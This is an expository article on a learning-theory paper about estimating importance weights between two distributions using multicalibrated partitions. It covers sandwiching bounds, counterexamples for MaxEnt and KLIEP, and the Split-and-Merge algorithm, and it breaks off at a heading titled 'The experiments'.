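# Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights, by Gopalan, Reingold, Sharan and Wieder

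## Importance weights and why they cannot be estimated point by point

In *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (2022), Parikshit Gopalan, Omer Reingold, Vatsal Sharan and Udi Wieder study how to estimate, from samples alone, how many times more likely a point is under one probability distribution than under another. They propose that estimates should be accurate on average within each of many overlapping subgroups, show that popular estimators can fall far short of this standard, and give an algorithm that meets it. Gopalan and Wieder were at VMware and Reingold was at Stanford University. Sharan was at MIT when the paper first went online in March 2021 and at the University of Southern California when the conference Algorithmic Learning Theory published it in 2022.

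Call the two distributions P and R. P is the prior, or source: what one expected to see, or where the old data came from. R is the target, which produces what one sees now. The importance weight of a point x, also called its density ratio, is

w*(x) = R(x) / P(x).

A weight of 1 means that x occurs as often as expected, and a weight of 10 means that it occurs ten times as often. We write w* for the true weights and w for an estimate of them. The analyst has only samples from P and R, not formulas for them. For example, a shop comparing this month's spending with last year's has only the receipts from each period.

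The weights of single points add up to facts about groups. Take any set C, draw x from P restricted to C, and average w*(x). With the sums running over the points of C, P(x) cancels:

Σ [P(x)/P(C)] · [R(x)/P(x)] = Σ R(x) / P(C) = R(C)/P(C).

So the average weight of a group is its share of R divided by its share of P.

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with a disease outbreak in a county. Each point is one person's demographic and medical record, P is the general population, and R is the people who fell ill. Let C be a subgroup defined by a few attributes, such as diabetic smokers over sixty. If they make up 2% of residents and 24% of patients (invented figures), their average weight is 12. A researcher's model w of the weights should meet two requirements, which Gopalan and colleagues call completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if a group is more than ten times as common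 among patients as among residents, the patients in it should get large estimated weights, ideally 10 or more on average. Otherwise the researcher may never notice the group. Soundness means that if the patients in a group get an average estimated weight of 10, the true weights in that group should also be large. Otherwise the model has raised a false alarm. Gopalan and colleagues express these requirements as lower and upper limits called sandwiching bounds.

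An average weight of 12 over C does not determine the weights of individual residents. Every resident might have weight 12, or half might have weight 20 and the other half 4. To find out which, one has to look at smaller sets, and in the limit at single points.

### What the weights are for

Several fields need this ratio, often under different names. In anomaly detection, P describes normal behaviour, R describes what the analyst observes, and the anomalies are the points with high weight. Flagging whatever is unlikely under P can miss these anomalies, and the first version of the paper, Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues (2021), gives a good example. Gregor Mendel's results in genetics are famously too close to the values his theory predicts. If P is a bell curve and the data crowd around its centre, a rule that flags unlikely points will flag the tails, where there are fewer observations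 than expected, and miss the suspicious excess in the middle, where the weights are high.

Domain adaptation is the problem of learning from labelled source data to predict well on a target for which only unlabelled data are available. A hospital may have diagnosed cases from one city and bare patient records from another. The usual assumption is covariate shift: the inputs x have different distributions in the two places, but the chance of each label y given x is the same. Let h be a predictor and L(h(x), y) its loss. Weighting each source example by w* then gives the target loss:

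E_P[w*(x) · L(h(x), y)] = Σ P(x) · [R(x)/P(x)] · E[L(h(x), y) | x] = Σ R(x) · E[L(h(x), y) | x] = E_R[L(h(x), y)].

The identity requires the inner expectation to be the same under P and R, which holds under covariate shift, and P to give some probability to every point that R can produce. It is exact for the true weights but gives no guarantee for estimated weights or for learning from a finite sample. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) warn in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that reweighting can greatly help on one task and badly hurt on another that looks the same from the training data.

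Information theorists use the weights to measure how far apart two distributions are. The KL divergence D(R‖P), for instance, is the average of log w*(x) under R. Estimates of such divergences are used to test whether two samples come from the same distribution, or whether two variables are independent.

In statistics and econometrics the weights appear as propensity scores. A propensity score is the probability that a person with characteristics x receives some treatment, and researchers use it to correct for the fact that treated and untreated people differ in other ways too. If P is the whole population and R the treated part of it, Bayes' rule gives

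Pr[treated | x] = Pr[treated] · w*(x),

so the score is the weight on a different scale. When a third of the population gets the treatment, a person with weight 1.5 had an even chance of getting it.

Errors at individual points matter more for some of these uses than for others. A divergence is a single average, so such errors may cancel out, but someone deciding whether a particular record is anomalous would like the weight of that record.

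### Why pointwise estimation fails

If a method could estimate the weights nearly correctly at most points from a modest number of samples, one could also use it for a simpler task, testing whether P and R are the same distribution. If they are the same, w* equals 1 everywhere. If they differ, w* falls below 1 somewhere, and the shortfall, averaged over P, is exactly half the ℓ1 distance between the two distributions (the sum of |P(x) − R(x)| over all points). So one could run the method, draw more points from P, and check how far the estimated weights fall below 1 on average. The shortfall at any point lies between 0 and 1, so the number of extra draws depends only on the desired precision, not on the size of the domain. Every lower bound on the samples needed for equality testing therefore also applies to any good pointwise estimator.

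Those bounds are severe. Let the domain have n points, and ask for a tester that is right with probability at least 2/3 when it has to tell P = R from an ℓ1 distance of at least ε. Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, whose work Gopalan and colleagues cite, give a tester whose sample size grows like n^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, and report a lower bound of order n^(2/3)/ε^(2/3) due to Paul Valiant. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, then settled the matter up to constant factors: the number of samples needed is of order

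max(n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), n^(1/2)/ε²).

That is better than learning both distributions outright, which takes on the order of n/ε² samples, but n can be very large. A record with d yes-or-no attributes can take 2^d values, so n^(2/3) becomes 2^(2d/3). Ignoring constants and ε, that is about a million samples for 30 attributes and about a trillion for 60. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that any reasonable pointwise approximation of w* needs a number of samples exponential in the dimension.

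If P is known to be uniform, the number of samples required drops to order √n/ε², a bound that Chan and colleagues credit to Liam Paninski, but for 60 attributes that is still about a billion. To see where the square root comes from, let R be uniform on a randomly chosen half of the domain, so that the true weights are 2 on that half and 0 on the rest. Until some point comes up twice, samples from R and P are both lists of distinct points in no particular pattern, and repeats become common only after about √n draws.

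Domain adaptation has a similar limitation. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) show that under covariate shift, the total number of samples required grows without bound as the domain grows. This holds even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, and even when a small known class contains a perfect predictor for the target.

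These are all limits on data, and they apply even to an analyst with unlimited computing time. The 2021 version of the paper instead uses cryptography to argue from limits on computing time. A pseudorandom generator is a fast procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer string, and it is secure if no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from truly random strings. Let P be the uniform distribution on d-bit strings, so each string has probability 2^(−d), and consider two possibilities for R.

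1. R is uniform too. Then R(x) = P(x) for every string, and all the true weights are 1.
2. R is the output of a secure generator on a random seed of, say, d/2 bits. There are 2^(d/2) seeds, so every string that can appear has probability at least 2^(−d/2). Its weight is at least 2^(−d/2)/2^(−d) = 2^(d/2). For d = 200 that is about 10^30. All other strings have weight 0, but nobody will ever draw one of them from R.

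Suppose an efficient algorithm could estimate the weights of samples from R. Even very crude estimates would have to be near 1 if R is uniform and enormous if R comes from the generator. Anyone could then use the algorithm to tell the generator's outputs from random strings, which contradicts the assumption that the generator is secure. So no efficient algorithm can estimate the weights, or determine from these samples whether every observation is, in the paper's words, "hugely anomalous or perfectly normal".

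This argument needs a cryptographic assumption that the sample bounds do not, but it shows that even plentiful data would not be enough. A single draw from R would almost certainly settle the question for someone who could check whether any of the 2^(d/2) seeds produces the string, but that search takes far too long. The difficulty holds even though P is as simple as a distribution can be and the analyst may know it exactly.

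The 2022 version drops the generator and relies on the sample bounds. It also criticizes two standard estimation methods instead of one, and states how many cells the final partition can have. The central definitions, the accuracy theorems and the algorithm are the same in both versions.

These are worst cases. They do not rule out good estimates for well-behaved distributions, which a large literature studies. If w* belongs to a parametric family that the analyst has guessed correctly, standard methods converge to w*. Some kernel methods, which compare the two samples through a very rich set of features, recover the true weights in the limit of infinite data. Gopalan and colleagues object that in most applications there is little reason to think the guessed family contains w*. If it doesn't, the method returns the best approximation within the family, and it is unclear how good that approximation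 is, especially on a given subgroup. Weights that are about right on average could still produce errors like those in the 2021 version's example, where a security firm's image software flags the movements of people of one ethnicity as anomalous far too often.

The difficulty in the generator example comes from one set, the strings that the generator can output. This set has probability 1 under R and almost none under P, and no efficient algorithm can recognise its members. Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights therefore requires accuracy only on a class of sets 𝒞, rather than at every point. The analyst chooses the class, and it is easy to tell whether a point belongs to any given set in it. For one such set C, R(C)/P(C) is a ratio of two proportions, and a few thousand samples can estimate each proportion reasonably well however large the domain is, as long as the set's probability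 is not tiny. But 𝒞 can be too large to check one set at a time, for example when it contains all subgroups that a decision tree of a given size can define.

### From calibrated predictions to calibrated weights

Getting the average right on every set in 𝒞 is still a fairly weak guarantee, as the group with weights 20 and 4 shows. For a stronger one, Gopalan and colleagues turned to research on fair prediction. Suppose a bank assigns each mortgage applicant x a score f(x), its estimate of the true probability p*(x) that the applicant will repay. The scores are calibrated if, for every value v, the applicants with score v have an average p* of about v. With calibrated scores, roughly 70% of the applicants scored 0.7 repay.

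Calibration on a whole protected group leaves room for a lazy predictor. If half of the group is certain to repay and the other half certain to default, a score of 0.5 for everybody is perfectly calibrated. It is also bad luck for the reliable half, and arguably discriminatory if the bank could have identified them from its own data. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration as the remedy. Reingold was one of the four authors, and the work appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. They fix a class 𝒞 of subgroups, which may overlap in complicated ways, and require for every C in 𝒞 and every score v that

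| E[p*(x) | x in C and f(x) = v] − v | ≤ α,

with an allowance for a small fraction of each group. Once the reliable half belongs to 𝒞, the uniform score of 0.5 fails.

The requirement at every score matters as much as the requirement on every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a group in which everyone's true probability is 1/2, but the predictor scores half of them 1 and the other half 0. The average score is right even though every individual score is wrong. They also explain that 𝒞 must be limited because accuracy on every conceivable subgroup would amount to perfect prediction for each individual, which is impossible from a small sample. Their compromise is to protect every group that a simple computation can identify, such as one defined by a combination of four attributes. The generator example shows that importance weights require much the same compromise.

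The same requirement applies when w*(x) replaces p*(x) and w(x) replaces f(x), so among the members of C that receive the weight v, the true weights should average about v. Each past mortgage comes with a label, repaid or not, and these labels average out to p*, but no draw from P or R comes with even a noisy reading of w*(x). The analyst has two unlabelled samples, and the only label available is which sample each point came from.

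Gopalan and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, all earlier work had been on supervised prediction, and that theirs appeared to be the first to bring notions of group fairness to unsupervised learning. They were discussing multicalibration and its successors, so it is safest to read the claim as limited to that line of research.

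## What the partition guarantees and where standard estimators fall short

The outbreak researcher can compute one number for any group C without knowing the true weights: the average estimated weight w(x) of the patients in it. Completeness puts a floor under this number and soundness puts a ceiling over it. Write E_{P|C} for an average over points drawn from P within C (the residents in the group) and E_{R|C} for an average over points drawn from R within C (the patients in it). Gopalan and colleagues ask that for every set C in 𝒞,

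E_{P|C}[w*(x)] ≤ E_{R|C}[w(x)] ≤ E_{R|C}[w*(x)].

These are the sandwiching bounds. The lower bound is R(C)/P(C), which is 12 for the diabetic smokers over sixty. The upper bound is the average true weight of the patients in that group, which is never smaller because points with high w* are more likely to be drawn from R. If half of the smokers have true weight 20 and the other half 4, five sixths of the patients in the group come from the first half. The upper bound is then (5/6)·20 + (1/6)·4 ≈ 17.3, and any average between 12 and 17.3 is acceptable.

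Soundness allows a group to have a high average estimated weight even if the group is no more common among patients than among residents. Suppose 99% of a group's residents have true weight 0.5 and the remaining 1% have weight 50.5. The group as a whole is equally common among patients and residents, yet its ceiling is about 25.8, because half of its patients come from the 1%. An average estimated weight of 25 would therefore pass. It would not be a false alarm, since many of these patients do have high weights, but we could learn little from it about the group as a whole.

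The bounds can also be written as a condition on how w and w* vary together. Drawing from R within C is the same as drawing from P within C with each point's chance multiplied by w*(x), so E_{R|C}[w] = E_{P|C}[w·w*] / E_{P|C}[w*]. Multiplying the bounds through by E_{P|C}[w*] gives

(E_{P|C}[w*])² ≤ E_{P|C}[w·w*] ≤ E_{P|C}[(w*)²].

Suppose w already has the right average on C under P. Then subtracting the left-hand side throughout leaves

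0 ≤ Cov(w, w*) ≤ Var(w*),

with covariance and variance taken under P within C. In other words, if one plots w against w* for the members of C and fits a straight line, its slope must lie between 0 and 1. The estimates may flatten the true differences within a group, but on the whole they may not reverse or exaggerate them.

### MaxEnt and log-linear KLIEP

Two standard methods get the average right but do not control the slope. The estimated weights w define a model Q of R, with Q(x) = w(x)P(x). Q is α-multi-accurate if |Q(C) − R(C)| ≤ α for every C in 𝒞. Dividing by P(C) shows that, on each set C, the averages of w and w* under P differ by at most α/P(C).

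Many distributions are multi-accurate, including R itself. The maximum entropy method, or MaxEnt, chooses the distribution Q closest to P, as measured by D(Q‖P). Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, used it to map where bird species live. Each point was a map cell, and the model had to match the average environmental conditions, such as temperature, where people had recorded the species.

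KLIEP, the Kullback-Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure, starts from a formula for the weights. The original version used a linear formula. Tsuboi, Kashima and colleagues (2009), in *Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Large-scale Covariate Shift Adaptation*, replaced it with an exponential one, which keeps the weights positive automatically. With the sets in 𝒞 as features it reads

w(x) = exp(Σ λ_C c(x) − λ₀),

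where c(x) is 1 if x belongs to C and 0 otherwise, and λ₀ makes the probabilities of Q add up to 1. The method picks the coefficients λ_C that minimise D(R‖Q), which amounts to maximising the average of log w(x) over the sample from R.

The two methods return the same Q. To see why, take exact constraints, α = 0. KLIEP maximises Σ λ_C R(C) − λ₀, and the derivative of this expression with respect to λ_C is R(C) − Q(C). At the maximum, then, Q(C) = R(C) for every C, so the fitted model is multi-accurate. Now compare it with any other multi-accurate distribution Q′. Since log w is a weighted sum of the indicators c(x), plus a constant, its average is the same under Q′ as under Q, and therefore

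D(Q′‖P) = D(Q′‖Q) + D(Q‖P) ≥ D(Q‖P).

So Q is also the MaxEnt solution, the multi-accurate distribution closest to P. Allowing a tolerance of α on each set in MaxEnt corresponds to adding a penalty of α·Σ|λ_C| to KLIEP. Gopalan and colleagues had not found the equivalence of the two methods stated in the literature, though it follows from known results on convex duality. They chose these methods partly because earlier work had found them to outperform other density-ratio estimators when the true weights lie outside the assumed family.

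### A counterexample with four points

Let the domain be the four two-bit strings, with P uniform, and let 𝒞 contain the four sets that fix one bit: first bit 0, first bit 1, second bit 0, and second bit 1. Under R, each bit is 1 with probability 5/8, but the bits are not independent. MaxEnt produces a distribution Q that matches these single-bit probabilities but makes the bits independent, so Q(11) = (5/8)² = 25/64.

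| Point | P | R | True weight w* | MaxEnt weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 9/16 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/2 | 15/16 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/2 | 15/16 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 25/16 |

Let C be the set of strings whose first bit is 1, namely 10 and 11. Its floor is (5/8)/(1/2) = 5/4. Within C, a draw from R gives 10 with probability 3/5 and 11 with probability 2/5, so the average MaxEnt weight is

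(3/5)·(15/16) + (2/5)·(25/16) = 19/16,

which is below the floor of 20/16. Under P the average MaxEnt weight on C is exactly 5/4, as multi-accuracy requires. The trouble is that MaxEnt gives the larger weight to 11 when the true weight is larger at 10, so the slope is −5/4. An analyst who flagged every point with a weight above 1 would report only 11, which is exactly as common as expected, and miss both of the points that really are over-represented.

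The exponential formula makes this unavoidable. With only single-bit terms in the exponent, w(00)·w(11) must equal w(01)·w(10), but for the true weights the first product is 0 and the second is 9/4. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities. Loosening the constraints makes the result worse in this example, because Q moves towards P and the average weight falls towards 1.

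MaxEnt exceeds the ceiling in a second example. P is again uniform, R assigns probabilities 2/16, 3/16, 6/16 and 5/16 to 00, 01, 10 and 11, and C is the set of strings whose second bit is 1. The true weights in C are 3/4 and 5/4, but MaxEnt assigns 5/8 and 11/8, a slope of 3/2 against the true weights. The average MaxEnt weight over C under R is 35/32, above the ceiling of 34/32.

These violations are small, about 5% and 3%. To enlarge the first, Gopalan and colleagues put k independent copies of the example side by side, giving strings of 2k bits, and take the set of strings in which the first bit of every pair is 1. Weights multiply across independent copies, so the floor becomes (5/4)^k while the MaxEnt average becomes (19/16)^k. Their ratio, (20/19)^k, grows without limit as k increases. This is how they prove Theorem 12, that for any factor B, MaxEnt falls below the floor by more than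 a factor of B in some cases and exceeds the ceiling by more than a factor of B in others.

The set becomes less probable as the gap grows. A gap of a factor of 2 requires 14 copies. The set is then about 22.7 times as common under R as under P but gets an average weight of only 11.1. Its probability under R is (5/8)^14, or about 0.0014. A factor of 10 requires 45 copies, and the set's probability falls below one in a billion. For the ceiling, a factor of 2 requires 24 copies, and the set has probability 2^(−24). So the theorem rules out any general guarantee for MaxEnt, but the construction does not show that MaxEnt makes large errors on groups that are common in the data.

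### Multicalibrated partitions

The alternative is to divide the domain into cells, disjoint sets that together cover it, and give every point in a cell S the same weight,

w(S) = R(S)/P(S).

To sample from the model Q, one draws a cell with its probability under R, then draws a point from P restricted to that cell. Q equals P when there is a single cell and R when every point has its own cell, but in the second case the weights must be estimated point by point, which no modest sample allows. The aim is to use few cells and still meet the guarantee for every set in 𝒞.

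A partition is α-multicalibrated if, for every cell S and every C in 𝒞,

|P(C|S) − R(C|S)| ≤ α.

Once we know which cell a point is in, then, membership in C says almost nothing about whether the point came from P or from R. The condition treats the two distributions alike, so a partition that works for R relative to P also works for P relative to R. Rearranging it gives

| w(S) − E_{P|C∩S}[w*(x)] | ≤ α·R(S)/P(C∩S),

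which is the calibration requirement of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues carried over to weights. Adding up the errors over all the cells shows that Q is α-multi-accurate as well.

In the first four-point example, the cells {00}, {11} and {01, 10} meet the condition exactly. Within {01, 10}, P and R both split evenly, so fixing either bit leaves a share of 1/2 under each. The cell {00} has probability 0 under R, which leaves R(C|S) undefined, but the equivalent form |Q(C∩S) − R(C∩S)| ≤ αR(S) holds with zero on both sides. The cell weights are 0, 1 and 3/2, and the average over C under R is

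(3/5)·(3/2) + (2/5)·1 = 1.3,

between the floor of 1.25 and the ceiling, which is also 1.3. The average sits right at the ceiling because w* takes only three values here and the cells recover all of them.

The cells usually will not recover w*, and they do not need to. In the pseudorandom generator example, the outputs have enormous true weights, but no efficient test can distinguish them from uniform strings. If no set in 𝒞 can distinguish them either, the whole domain forms a single multicalibrated cell with weight 1. The sandwiching bounds hold, with a lower bound of about 1 and an enormous upper bound. An estimator can therefore satisfy the bounds while missing every anomaly that the sets in 𝒞 cannot detect.

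### Why multicalibration implies the bounds

The proof is short when α = 0. In each cell, the members of C have true weights that average exactly w(S) under P, and the estimated weight is w(S) for all of them. So within the cell the average of w·w* is w(S)², and averaging over cells, in proportion to how much of C each one holds, gives

E_{P|C}[w·w*] = E_{P|C}[w(S)²].

The average of a square is at least the square of the average, and w(S) and w* have the same average over C, so the right-hand side is at least (E_{P|C}[w*])². Within each cell, w(S) is the average true weight, so by the same inequality w(S)² is at most the average of (w*)² there. Averaging over cells shows that the right-hand side is at most E_{P|C}[(w*)²].

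With α > 0, each replacement of an average true weight by w(S) introduces an error of up to α·R(S)/P(C∩S). After weighting and summing, the error in E_{P|C}[w·w*] is at most α‖w‖²/P(C), where

‖w‖² = E_P[w(x)²] = Σ R(S)²/P(S)

is the mean squared weight. Dividing by R(C)/P(C), to return to the original form of the bounds, turns this into α‖w‖²/R(C).

Some slack is needed. In the four-point example, merging all points except 00 into one cell gives a partition that is multicalibrated with α = 1/24. The large cell has weight 4/3, and the average over C is 1.33, just over the ceiling of 1.3. Gopalan and colleagues give reasons why the slack should depend on R(C) and on the size of the weights. We cannot tell from a finite sample whether a set has probability 0 or is just very rare. And if a cell holds a tenth of the sample from R and no points from P, its weight might be large or infinite.

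### A missing term in the lower bound

Theorem 5 of the paper states the guarantee as

R(C)/P(C) − 2α‖w‖²/R(C) ≤ E_{R|C}[w] ≤ E_{R|C}[w*] + 3α‖w‖²/R(C).

The upper bound is correct, but the lower one is false as printed. One counterexample has a single cell, so that w = 1 everywhere, and a single set C in 𝒞, with P(C) = 0.01 and R(C) = 0.11. This partition is multicalibrated with α = 0.1, but the printed lower bound would require 11 − 0.2/0.11 ≤ 1, or 9.18 ≤ 1.

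The slip occurs where the proof squares the inequality E_{P|C}[w(S)] ≥ R(C)/P(C) − α/P(C). The cross term should be 2α·R(C)/P(C)², but the proof has P(C) without the square. The first version by Gopalan and colleagues contains the same mistake. Both versions include the missing term in a later and more general result, Theorem 8 in the published numbering. It allows two exceptional cells that need not satisfy the calibration condition: T₀, with P(T₀) at most β and no larger than R(T₀), and T₁, with R(T₁) at most β and no larger than P(T₁). Writing ℓ = α‖w‖² + √β·(E_P[w⁴])^(1/2), the theorem gives

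R(C)/P(C) − 2ℓ/R(C) − 2(α + 2β)/P(C) ≤ E_{R|C}[w] ≤ E_{R|C}[w*] + 3ℓ/R(C).

Setting β = 0 yields the corrected lower bound for an ordinary multicalibrated partition:

R(C)/P(C) − 2α‖w‖²/R(C) − 2α/P(C) ≤ E_{R|C}[w].

In the test case the left-hand side is now about −10.8, so the bound is true but tells us nothing.

The extra term is larger than the existing one whenever R(C)/P(C) exceeds ‖w‖², so it matters most for strongly over-represented groups, which completeness is meant to catch. For the diabetic smokers, who make up 2% of residents and 24% of patients, suppose the mean squared weight ‖w‖² is 3.5. With α = 0.01, the corrected bound guarantees an average weight of about 10.7 instead of 12, and most of the loss comes from the new term. With α = 0.05, the guarantee drops to 5.5, while the printed bound would give 10.5.

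Completeness is therefore weak for groups that are rare under P unless α is small. Keeping the loss from the new term well below one unit of weight requires α well below P(C). As a fraction of the true ratio, the loss is 2α/R(C), which is smaller if the group is common among patients. But a group with 0.1% of residents and 0.2% of patients is rare in both populations. At α = 0.01 its guarantee is vacuous, and even at α = 0.0001 the floor is 1.45, compared with a true ratio of 2.

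### The same bounds for logarithms

*KL Divergence Estimation with Multi-group Attribution* (Gopalan, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by an overlapping team, proves similar bounds for log w. When Q(C) = R(C), multi-accuracy is enough to guarantee the ceiling, because the average of log w* exceeds that of log w by a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. MaxEnt is therefore sound on the logarithmic scale. In the example where it exceeded the earlier ceiling, the average of log w is 0.023 and the limit is 0.032.

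Multi-accuracy is still not enough to guarantee the floor on the logarithmic scale. The follow-up uses another four-point example, in which P is uniform and R assigns probabilities 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 1/2 to 00, 01, 10 and 11. P and R agree on the two strings whose first bit is 0, so both true weights are 1. MaxEnt assigns these strings weights of 1/2 and 3/2. The weights average to 1, so they satisfy the original sandwiching bounds despite being wrong for both strings. But the average of log w is −0.14, which violates the logarithmic bound's floor of log 1 = 0.

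A multicalibrated partition satisfies both logarithmic bounds up to a slack that depends on α, R(C) and the logarithm of the most extreme weight. The slack includes no separate penalty for a small P(C).

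## Building the partition, its cost and its measured performance

Checking directly whether a cell is calibrated requires comparing P and R on every set in 𝒞, which may be infinite. Gopalan and colleagues instead do this check with a classifier that guesses whether a point was sampled from P or R.

### Finding a set that separates the samples

Toss a fair coin. On tails, draw x from P and label it 0. On heads, draw x from R and label it 1. Any set C can now serve as a classifier that guesses 1 for its members and 0 for all other points. Its guess is right with probability

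½·(1 − P(C)) + ½·R(C) = ½ + ½·(R(C) − P(C)).

So if membership in a set predicts the labels better than chance, the set has different probabilities under R and P, and the advantage over chance is half the difference between them. In the first four-point example, strings that start with 1 have probability 5/8 under R and 1/2 under P, so guessing R for these strings and P for the rest is correct 9/16 of the time. Swapping the labels finds sets that are more common under P.

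The algorithm needs a weak agnostic learner for 𝒞. If some set in 𝒞 predicts the label correctly with probability at least (1 + α)/2, the learner uses L labelled samples to find a set that does so with probability at least (1 + α′)/2, where α′ is positive but may be much smaller than α. By the formula above, whenever some set has a gap of α between P and R, the learner finds one with a gap of at least α′. In Gopalan and colleagues' informal example, some set is 70% accurate and the learner finds one that is 51% accurate, so α = 0.4 and α′ = 0.02.

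The paper assumes such a learner exists but does not construct one. For simplicity, the definition also ignores the chance that the learner fails. In practice, an off-the-shelf classifier serves as the learner. According to the paper's 2021 version, MaxEnt relies on the same learnability assumption, so the stronger guarantee does not require a stronger learner.

### Split and Merge

The algorithm adapts a boosting method by Yishay Mansour and David McAllester. Boosting combines many weak classifiers into a good one. The algorithm starts with the whole domain as a single cell, so Q = P, and then uses two operations.

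*Split* runs the learner on samples from P and R that fall in one cell S. If the learner finds a set C with |P(C|S) − R(C|S)| ≥ α′, the algorithm divides S into two cells, one inside C and one outside it, and gives each its own weight.

*Merge* limits the number of cells by dividing the range of weights into m intervals, each spanning a factor of e^δ, and joining all cells whose weights lie in the same interval. The algorithm runs *Merge* whenever the number of cells reaches 2m.

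The four-point example needs three splits. Here D(Q‖P) is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Cells | Gap used for the split | D(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | – | 0 |
| {00, 01}, {10, 11} | 1/8 | 0.0316 |
| {00, 01}, {10}, {11} | 1/10 | 0.0442 |
| {00}, {01}, {10}, {11} | 1/2 | 0.3041 |

The last value is D(R‖P), so Q now equals R. Most of the increase comes from the third split, which isolates 00, the string with probability 0 under R. Merging can then rejoin 01 and 10 without changing Q, because both have weight 3/2. If the learner could find only gaps above 1/10, the cell {10, 11} would not be split and would have weight 5/4.

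Several rounds of splitting and merging produce a branching program, which resembles a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. To look up a new record's weight, one follows a path through the program, checking at each step whether the record belongs to a particular set in 𝒞.

### The two exceptional cells

If a cell contains almost none of one sample, the algorithm cannot estimate its weight accurately, so it sets such cells aside using thresholds that depend on a parameter β. It sets a new cell aside if the cell's weight is at least 2/β or at most β/2. After the splitting ends, it also sets aside any remaining cell whose probability under P or R is below β/(4m). Cells that are rare under P go into T₀ and those that are rare under R go into T₁, the two exceptional cells that Theorem 8 exempts from calibration.

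These rules keep P(T₀) at or below β. Cells with weight at least 2/β have a combined probability of at most β/2 under P, since their total under R cannot exceed 1. At most 2m cells remain at the end, so the tiny ones among them add at most 2m·β/(4m) = β/2. The argument for R(T₁) is the same with the roles reversed. During the loop, the printed pseudocode instead sets new cells aside for tiny probability rather than extreme weight. The proof requires the weight rule, because over many rounds the number of tiny cells could far exceed 2m.

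Changing P only inside T₀ and R only inside T₁ makes the partition α-multicalibrated for the altered distributions, so the exceptions affect at most a fraction β of each distribution. But T₀ can hold a large share of R, and those points may matter most in anomaly detection. A smaller β leaves fewer exceptions but requires more cells and more samples.

### Why the algorithm stops

The proof tracks D(Q‖P), which starts at 0 and can never exceed D(R‖P), because grouping points into cells cannot increase a KL divergence. Splitting S by C raises it by exactly R(S) times the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability R(C|S) and the other with probability P(C|S). Pinsker's inequality puts this divergence at no less than twice the squared gap, so each split gains at least

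2·R(S)·α′².

Both versions of the paper state a gain of 4R(S)α′², which is too large. The first split above is a counterexample, with R(S) = 1 and a gap of 1/8. The printed formula gives 4/64 = 0.0625 nats, but the actual gain is 0.0316 nats, just above the correct bound of 0.03125. Measured in bits, the actual gain is 0.0456, which is still less than 0.0625.

The error affects the choice of δ. Merging loses at most δ, because the weights it joins differ by at most a factor of e^δ. Between two merges there are at least m splits, each on a cell with R(S) ≥ β/(4m), so together they gain at least

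m · β/(4m) · 2α′² = βα′²/2.

With the corrected gain, the paper's choice of δ = βα′²/2 does not guarantee progress. Halving δ to βα′²/4 repairs the proof. Each round of splits and one merge then raises D(Q‖P) by at least δ, so there are at most D(R‖P)/δ rounds. When the learner finds no further set to split on, every ordinary cell is calibrated to within α.

The repair changes only constants, so the paper's Theorem 16 still holds as stated. The partition has O(log(1/β)/(α′²β)) cells. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm takes about D(R‖P)/(β²α′⁴) steps and makes a similar number of calls to the learner, each of which needs about L/(β²α′²) samples from each distribution. A call needs this many samples because the learner may have to work inside a cell of probability β/(4m), which most draws miss.

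These bounds depend on the size of the domain and the number of sets in 𝒞 only through L. The theorem bounds the number of calls to the learner but not the time each call takes. If R can produce points that P cannot, D(R‖P) is infinite and the theorem gives no finite bound on the number of steps, even though the exceptional cells are meant to handle such cases.

The constants are large. With α′ = β = 0.1, the printed δ gives m = 11,983, and the repaired δ gives 23,966. The smallest cells the algorithm may try to split then have probability of about one in a million, so collecting 1,000 examples from such a cell would take nearly a billion draws. With D(R‖P) = 1 nat, the bound on the number of steps is about 190 million. These are worst-case limits, and a real run may stop far sooner.

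### Attributing a divergence to subgroups

The paper contains no experiments and describes implementation as the next step. Gopalan, Reingold, Sharan and Wieder took that step with Nina Narodytska in their 2022 follow-up on KL divergence. They imagine a researcher who compares two outbreaks of a disease, finds a large divergence between them, and wants to know which groups of patients account for it.

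Let r and p be the shares of R and P that fall in a group C, and let Δ(C) be the KL divergence of R from P when both are restricted to C. With C̄ for everyone outside the group, the total divergence splits into three parts:

D(R‖P) = d(r, p) + r·Δ(C) + (1 − r)·Δ(C̄),

where d is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The first part reflects a change in the group's size, and a multi-accurate model estimates it well. The second reflects changes within the group, and estimating it runs into the same kind of sample bounds as estimating weights point by point.

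The follow-up therefore sets a weaker requirement: within every C in 𝒞, the divergence of R from P should equal the divergence of R from Q plus that of Q from P. Gopalan and colleagues call this the Pythagorean property. Since no term can be negative, the change within a group under the model is never larger than the real change, and Q is at least as close to R as P was within every group. A multicalibrated partition, even one whose cells are calibrated only on average, has the property up to an error of 2α·log‖w‖_∞/R(C), where ‖w‖_∞ is the largest value of w or 1/w.

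MaxEnt lacks the Pythagorean property, which holds exactly when two estimates of a group's internal divergence agree. Both estimates average the rescaled logarithms of MaxEnt's weights, one over Q and the other over R. In the follow-up's four-point example, the group of strings whose first bit is 0 has an internal divergence of zero, but the estimate is 0.131 nats over Q and −0.144 nats over R.

### The experiments

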